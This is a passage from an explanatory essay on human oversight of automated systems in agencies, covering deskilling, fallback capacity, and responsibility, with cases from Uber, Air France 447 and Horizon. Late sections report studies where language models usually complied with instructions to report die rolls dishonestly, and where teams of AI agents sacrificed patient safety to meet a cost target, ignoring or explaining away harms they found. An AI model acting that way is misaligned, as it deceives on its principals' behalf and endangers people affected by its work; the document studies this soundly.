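Others expect better tools to solve the problem, and AI reviewers are already useful. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which determine whether a tool does more good than harm when errors are rare. Still, a tool that flags most errors cheaply could help pick out the risky cases, which is what the five-minute checks need most. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are part of the solution, but argue that no interface alone can fully address the fatigue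 of long approval sessions or a mismatch between what a reviewer can do and how the system works.

The third objection, that better models will make review unnecessary, is partly right. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and Passi and Singh expect failures to become rarer but not to disappear. Neither reply shows that people should keep reviewing every output. If a system gets only 50 of 10,000 outputs wrong, five-minute checks of every case would correct 40 errors and introduce 199 new ones. An agency with such a system should stop checking every case unless a missed error does at least five times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

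The agency would still need people to investigate the riskiest cases and a random sample of the others, because an error rate measured this year may not hold after an update or a change in the law. These reviewers would see very few errors, so the agency would have to make sure they could still recognise one.

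## Keeping human skill and a working fallback

An agency that keeps people only for the riskiest cases also needs to know what they could do if the system stopped. The fallback is the people, skills and procedures the agency relies on when a system fails or someone switches it off. Keeping officers able to assess claims manually is harder than writing it into a plan, because they assess almost none that way while the system works.

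### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that people who only supervise a system lose practice at the work. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers who thought operators were unreliable automated every task they could specify. Operators were left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, and they had to take over when the system failed.

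Bainbridge described how manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction.

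Operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but the opposite is likely.

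The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. The same applies to a benefits agency that has just bought a fraud algorithm. Its officers learned the job without the algorithm, so if they handle a failure well in the second year, that is little evidence of how well their successors will handle one in the tenth.

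The last irony is that the most successful systems may require the greatest spending on training, because they rarely need anyone to intervene. An agency is unlikely to have subtracted that spending from its expected savings. Operators may care about their skills more than their employers do. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

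### Out of the loop

People who have only been supervising an automated process often perform worse when they take over than people who have been running it all along. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is lost skill. Another is a lack of situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Even a highly skilled person can lack it if she has just arrived, and someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to build it first. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

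A fatal accident in 2018 shows what can happen when designers rely on a supervisor who is not actively involved in control. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructs it from the official investigation and other reports. A self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and lost the record of her path each time. Uber assumed that the operator would intervene, so it had not designed the software to brake hard when a crash was imminent. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

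The operator had been looking away from the road for 34 per cent of the drive, and records indicate her phone was streaming a television show. Uber's cars had driven that circuit about 50,000 times. Five months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it had no system for checking whether they were watching the road. An attentive operator might have seen Herzberg and braked, but nobody could have relied on the alarm.

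### Air France 447

The same problem can affect trained professionals in a heavily regulated industry. On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew, according to *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France* by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

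AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' account of how the accident began. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections against stalling. The pilots then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

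The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Skift reported that it fell for four minutes in darkness. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports the chief investigator's conclusion that the copilots never understood they were in a stall.

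This closely follows Bainbridge's pattern. The automation had been flying the aircraft and disengaged just when the speed readings became unreliable. The copilots had to work out what was wrong while flying by hand, with less automatic protection than usual.

Other causes also mattered. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had shortcomings, and work to replace them began on 30 May, the day before the flight left. The European regulator had studied earlier icing cases and confirmed how serious they were, but decided not to make replacement mandatory. The pilots' training met regulatory standards, but the investigators called for better training, so the standards were probably too low. The BEA's director said that the crew had not understood the situation but that the same thing could have happened to another crew. The BEA made 25 new safety recommendations, which also covered cockpit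 design.

One accident is enough to show that an institution can have qualified people on duty, whose training meets every rule, and still lack a working fallback. But it doesn't establish that automation makes flying more dangerous, since nobody can list the crashes that autopilots have prevented.

### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

There is little direct evidence that using AI at work makes people lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured this loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. A common measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in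 which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, the clinics used the AI on some days but not others. On the days without it, the doctors found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies, or 22.4 per cent. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

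The study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall. The clinics assigned AI to particular days, but every doctor worked with it, so there was no comparison group without it that winter. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

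The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients probably differed in other ways, and that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Chance may also explain part of the fall. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, saw it drop by 12.1 percentage points, and a rate that starts high partly through luck tends to fall anyway.

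Doctors also found adenomas less often than expected on the days with AI, which is hard to explain if they simply relaxed on the days without it. They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies on the days with AI, below the original 28.4 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms, so doctors who were as good as before should have reached about 34 per cent (28.4 × 1.2) with the AI on. A change in patients or workload, or a general loss of attention, would lower the rate on both kinds of day.

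If the loss of skill is real, it also weakens the evidence for the AI's benefits. Trials often compare colonoscopies with and without AI, and if doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, the comparison will overstate how much the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou replies that it is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

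Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
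|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the period before the AI was introduced and the period after it was removed. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but most of their apparent improvement afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy, because the doctors who performed most of them in the last period had found more polyps from the start. The study therefore found neither lost skill nor lasting learning. It was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

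Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But if the AI failed suddenly, doctors would have to see their first patients before they had readjusted.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half its endoscopy rooms, and found no decline in adenoma detection in procedures done without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out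 that doctors in the study found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, with a cancer rate more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor proxy for what matters, and a steady rate is weak evidence that skill has survived.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors, instead of days, to work with or without AI for several months. It would then test all the doctors without AI, immediately and again some weeks later.

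### Never acquiring the skill

Someone who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, which is not an option for someone who never learned it. The evidence on learning is better than the evidence on skill loss because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked software developers to learn a programming library that none of them knew. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that, among the 52 participants, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. The AI users were not significantly faster. According to InfoQ (2026), participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. The Decoder's *AI coding tools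 hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that people without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. Debugging was one of the abilities that suffered, and developers need it to find mistakes in AI-written code.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on ordinary adults. The researchers gave participants fraction problems and gave some participants a chatbot that already had the solutions. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid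 exclusion by copying its answers.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but remained statistically significant. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Most of the harm appeared among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. This comparison is less reliable because people chose how to use the chatbot. People who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who had no chatbot. Neither group used AI, so those who chose to avoid it were probably keener or more able. Some of those who asked for answers might likewise have done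 badly anyway. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show a lasting effect.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People used AI more when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower growth in skill among most of them, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests, where AI is banned. The study suggests that such contests select people who use AI to practise more and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. It did not assign anyone to use AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

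Learning with AI is not always harmful. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after months with AI than before, perhaps because they still had to steer the instrument and inspect the bowel themselves. The danger is greater when the AI does the part of the task that a beginner needs to practise.

An agency may not notice this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on how people use AI mainly record the use of skills they already have, and show little about whether they are forming new ones. It does not treat current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. But a recruit in the benefits office could clear as many files as a veteran while learning little about how to assess a file. The agency would find out only by giving her some files to assess without the system.

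### When losing a skill does not matter

Most office workers can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, but this causes little trouble because calculators are cheap and there is usually another one nearby. Similarly, a doctor who forgot how to fill in a billing form would be no worse at treating patients, and *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* lists billing, along with documentation and scheduling, among the repetitive tasks that AI could take over.

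Bainbridge's advice on taking over from a failed system suggests that human skill matters most when the work has to continue and people have enough time to do it. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down and nobody needs to run the process by hand. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, human skill won't help, so the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

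A single agency may have work of each kind. If its fraud algorithm stops for three days, it can pay claims as usual and look for fraud afterwards, though some payments will be wrong. If the system that assesses new claims stops, people with no other income are left waiting for money.

Even if the system never stops working, an agency also needs skilled people to check it. An officer who cannot assess a claim cannot tell whether the system assessed it correctly or establish the right answers for a test. Checking the system takes fewer people than taking over its work. An agency might decide that it does not need 50 officers who can assess claims quickly, but it should keep several who can assess them well.

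### How much work the fallback can absorb

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and the fallback staff can handle 2,000. During a three-day outage, 30,000 cases arrive and the staff decide 6,000, which leaves a backlog of 24,000. If the system handles only new cases once it works again, the staff need 12 more days to clear the backlog.

In general, let D be the number of cases that arrive each day, F the number the fallback staff can handle and T the length of the outage in days. The backlog is T·(D − F), and the time needed to clear it is

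T·(D − F) / F.

A modest loss of skill can therefore cause a much longer delay. If staff who are out of practice work at half the speed, the backlog grows a little but takes more than twice as long to clear:

| Cases the staff can handle per day | Backlog after three days | Days needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 24,000 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 21,000 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 3 |

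The order in which staff take cases matters as much as the number they can decide. If 1,500 of each day's cases are urgent, staff who can decide 2,000 cases a day can decide all the urgent ones on the day they arrive, provided they take those first. If they take cases in order of arrival, an urgent case that arrives at the end of the outage will wait 12 days. If the system normally picks out the urgent cases, the staff need another way to do it.

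These figures also assume that the staff have no other work, but they may be the people who review the system's output. If all of them work on the outage and then the backlog, nobody will review anything for 15 days, including the first 12 days after the repair, when a new fault is quite likely. If half of them go back to reviewing once the system returns, clearing the backlog will take 24 days.

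The system could help if it has spare capacity. If it can handle 14,000 cases a day, it can take 4,000 old cases as well as the 10,000 new ones, and together with the staff it will clear the backlog in four days. The agency should first make sure the fault has gone, since it would be sending more cases than usual through a system that has just failed.

### Practice and drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A benefits agency could have officers decide a random 1 per cent of cases, or 100 a day, before they see the system's output. Rotating reviewers through this work would also give them a break from reviewing.

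If the system errs in 5 per cent of cases and the officers in 8 per cent, officers who decide 100 cases a day unaided will make about three more errors a day than the system would have made. To protect claimants, the agency can compare each decision with the system's before sending the letter, and have someone investigate any differences.

The agency can also use the same cases to check whether skill is declining, provided it establishes the right answers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the officers' error rate from 8 to 12 per cent, it would need about 900 cases in each of two periods. At 100 cases a day, each period would last nine days. None of the research described here establishes how much practice is enough. A large agency could find out by randomly giving some officers more unaided work than others and testing all of them after six months.

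Practice on ordinary cases will not prepare people for unusual failures, so they also need drills. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so drills should teach general methods of diagnosing faults. She thought written procedures were inadequate on their own, because they cannot cover everything and the operator has to fill the gaps. An agency could replay a day of closed files with a mistaken rule in the software and leave the staff to find the error.

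The design of the system can make their job easier. Automatic control may compensate for a developing fault and so hide it until it is too late to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". For example, if employers' pay records stop arriving, software that assesses claims should halt and raise an alarm instead of treating everyone's income as zero.

### Testing the off switch

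An agency won't know whether it can work without a system until it has switched the system off. It can first test this in one office at a quiet time, with engineers ready to restore the service, and later repeat the test on an ordinary working day without warning the staff.

1. Name the people who may switch the system off, and have one of them do it without help from the supplier. Macrae notes that Uber's operators and other staff could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem.
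2. Check that everything has stopped, including letters waiting to go out, payments due for suspension, and tasks that an AI agent has passed to other agents.
3. Measure how long it takes before staff decide their first case, how many cases they decide in a day and how many they get wrong.
4. List the other systems that stop working or carry on with old data.
5. Switch the system back on, and check that it does not repeat or reverse the decisions people made while it was off.

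The staff will need records that show, for every open case, what the system has decided and on what evidence, what the agency has told the claimant, and what must happen next. The agency should keep a copy that people can read when the system is down. It can test the records by giving an officer ten open cases she has never seen and timing how long she takes to understand them. Making officers keep a log while the system runs is unlikely to help, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

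### When reliance counts as dependence

An institution can tell whether it has become dependent on a system only if it decides in advance what losses it would accept from doing without it. It should preferably decide this before buying the system, because afterwards it will have a reason to set the limit high.

Suppose the agency decides that no outage may delay a claim by more than ten working days. If its staff can handle 2,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each day, and take them in order, the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and the longest outage the agency can absorb is 10 × 2,000 / 8,000 = 2.5 days. If a three-day outage is plausible, the agency already depends on the system, and would need staff who can handle about 2,310 cases a day to meet its limit. If the next drill shows that staff now handle only 1,500 a day, the longest tolerable outage falls to about 1.8 days. The agency should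 also set a limit on errors, since staff can meet the deadline by deciding carelessly.

An agency that crosses its threshold can train more people, give the system fewer cases or arrange for a second system to take over. The second system must not share the first one's weaknesses, such as reliance on the same supplier or data centre, and it will be harder to find if every agency has bought the same product. If the agency decides instead that the savings justify the dependence, a named official should approve that decision, and the agency should publish an estimate of how long claimants would wait if the system failed.

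## Assigning responsibility and giving people a way to object

An official who approves an agency's reliance on a system can be held responsible for that choice. It is less clear who should be held responsible when the system wrongly stops one claimant's payments. The engineers never saw her file, the manager who bought the software did not choose the outcome, and the officer who approved the decision had little time and no independent evidence. The claimant needs someone to correct the decision and may also want someone to compensate her or take the blame, but these need not be the same person.

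### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With older machines, the instructions showed who had control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

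A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. No operator set the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own settings. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

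One reply is that designers and deployers can accept responsibility beforehand. The manufacturer could not foresee that particular delay, but Matthias himself says that errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. A company that knows this can decide how much harm to risk and who will pay for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) compares this to settling an important matter by tossing a coin. The person who tosses it cannot predict the result, but she is still responsible for it because she chose the method.

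Lawmakers can set rules for who is responsible. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) describes a proposal by the English and Scottish Law Commissions for self-driving cars. The organisations that supply and maintain the driving system would be liable if the car is autonomous, and the driver would be responsible otherwise. The paper concludes from this that, in general, an inquiry must be able to trace every decision to an identifiable person or role-holder.

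Another reply is that the responsibility gap is often an excuse. Matthias's argument covers only harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, so it does not apply to a supplier that skipped an obvious test, or to a department whose lawyers had warned it, as in Robodebt. Before accepting that nobody is responsible, an investigator should find out who knew how the system could fail and who could have prevented the failure.

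These replies do not close the gap completely. A law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that political determination to find a culprit cannot supply these. Sometimes nobody is to blame because everyone was careful. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, and society bears the cost. An agency can likewise bear the cost of a claimant's loss, so the lack of a culprit is a poor reason to leave her without her money.

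Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reject the search for a single responsible actor. They discuss a wristband that warns a boy with compulsive handwashing when his stress is rising. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor data whose processing they barely understand. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations among all of them. This is a fair description of how harm can come about, but a person who wants to object needs a specific place to send the complaint. An institution can give one office the duty to reply while accepting that many people contributed to the error.

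### Blame for the nearest person

When control is spread among many people, the public may still blame just one of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming someone who barely controlled a technology protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that cooled the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the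 emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, meaning error by the operators. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Human error could also include the decisions of the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe. They had more control over the operators' working conditions than the operators did, but received less of the blame.

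The person nearest an accident does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, but this was nearly two years after the first overdose, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly soon after a well-publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common crumple zones are, but they give an institution a reason to examine design and staffing before it blames anyone.

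### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a way to find out whether anyone had enough control to be responsible. They wrote about autonomous weapons. Governments had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but not on what that meant. The two authors argue that such control has two necessary conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Its behaviour should change when morally relevant facts change and should not depend on irrelevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it was given but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

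The second condition, tracing, is that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That same person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its acts. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, neither the programmers nor the commander meet the condition.

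Control in this sense does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is guilty. The theory also does not specify whose reasons count, and people can disagree about that.

### The conditions applied to the Uber crash

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe is a useful case because the US National Transportation Safety Board documented both the software and the company in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report does not apply the two conditions, but it contains most of the facts needed to do so.

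The car should have responded to the fact that a person was in its path. The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered people doing this. If avoiding a crash required hard braking, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not use it to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. The design therefore responded better to the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms than to the pedestrian's safety. The tracking condition could be met only if the operator made up for this, and she was looking at her phone.

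Tracing is harder to judge. The operator had been trained and knew how the system worked, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But it concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. The company had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The engineers could understand the software and the operator could understand her duty, but the report identifies nobody who both understood how badly the software and the operator would work together and accepted responsibility for the result. On this evidence, tracing failed for the design of the test programme, but not for the operator's decision to watch a video.

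Only the operator was held criminally responsible. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). She deserved some of the blame, so she is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. But her conviction did not address the braking software or the lack of supervision. Uber changed those itself by allowing the software to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact, putting a second operator back in each car, and installing cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

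A benefits agency can apply the conditions before anything goes wrong. To check tracking, it can rerun closed cases and see whether the outcome changes when it alters a relevant fact, such as the date on a redundancy letter, and stays the same when it alters something irrelevant, such as the letter's format. To check tracing, it can ask the official who would answer to claimants to explain, without the supplier's help, which cases the system gets wrong. If she can't, the agency should train her or give the responsibility to someone who can.

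### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Delegation can also make people behave worse, because it lets them get a dishonest result without asking for it explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this in a series of online experiments. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

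| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3" | About 75% |
| They chose examples for the machine to learn from, ranging from honest to dishonest | About half |
| They set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit | About 12 to 16% |

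A person who writes "if the roll is 3, report 6" has written down a lie, while someone who moves a slider towards profit gets the same money but can tell herself that she only set a goal. The pattern held whether people chose to delegate or had to. The experiments used small payments and a game in which lying had no visible victim, so the rates of lying would probably differ at work. Some people may also have taken the slider to mean that trading accuracy for profit was part of the game.

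In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either human agents or language models. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents refused more often than not, even though refusing cost them money. The models usually complied, though they dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more. Explicit bans on cheating in the particular task reduced compliance more than general appeals to ethics did, but usually did not eliminate it.

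An office loses a safeguard when it replaces staff who might refuse an improper instruction with software that probably won't. An agency that tells a system to maximise savings may end up stopping an honest person's payments without ever having to tell an employee to do it. It would be safer to require managers to sign a written statement of which errors they will accept in pursuit of a goal, so that an auditor could judge the instruction as well as the result.

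### Teams of agents

When AI agents divide up a job, responsibility can also end up with none of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents built on the same model. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

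The agents could not meet both of their goals, so they had to choose which to sacrifice. They had been told to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient. The budget allowed them to treat only 14 patients, half the number with sepsis.

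Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A single agent's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that a team of copies will be safe.

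Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for harm. When they did find a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's. Each agent may have been following its instructions sensibly, since agents that change work outside their assigned task can also cause harm.

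Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, but the results varied across models. The only reliable remedy on the sepsis task was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and have a safety lead apply them.

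All the models came from Anthropic, and the conflict between safety and cost was built into the task, so other teams may behave differently. A safety lead can make a team's work safer, but it only partly settles who is responsible, because a patient's family cannot hold an agent accountable. The hospital would still need a named person who approved the requirements and can explain why the software treats some patients and not others.

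### Horizon

The British Post Office case shows what can happen when an institution trusts a system's records and nobody has a duty to investigate objections. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon reported a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster repay it. It prosecuted many who could not, and courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

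Horizon had bugs that could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely. In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry also heard evidence that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened.

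Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, telephoned for help 91 times as unexplained shortfalls appeared in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon was working properly and the shortfall was real. The court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. He had repeatedly told the Post Office that something was wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have proved it.

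A rule of evidence made this imbalance worse in criminal cases. A 1984 law required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but the accused first had to produce some evidence of a fault to challenge the computer record. Sub-postmasters could deny taking anything, but they usually had no access to the error logs.

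The presumption also overlooks that a system can work properly nearly everywhere and still be the most likely cause of a particular shortfall. Suppose that in one year software errors create a false shortfall in 1 per cent of 10,000 branches, and theft creates a real one in 0.5 per cent. If there are no other causes, 100 of the 150 shortfalls are false, so two-thirds of the people the system implicates are innocent, even though it was right about 99 per cent of branches. A court needs to know how often shortfalls like the one in front of it turn out to be real, and it can't learn that from a general assurance that the system is reliable.

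In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall shown by its Horizon system as a proven loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. A reasonable replacement would require an organisation that relies on a disputed record to disclose the system's known faults, its error logs and who could alter the data. This would take little work for a parking machine and would have changed the Horizon trials.

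### What European law requires

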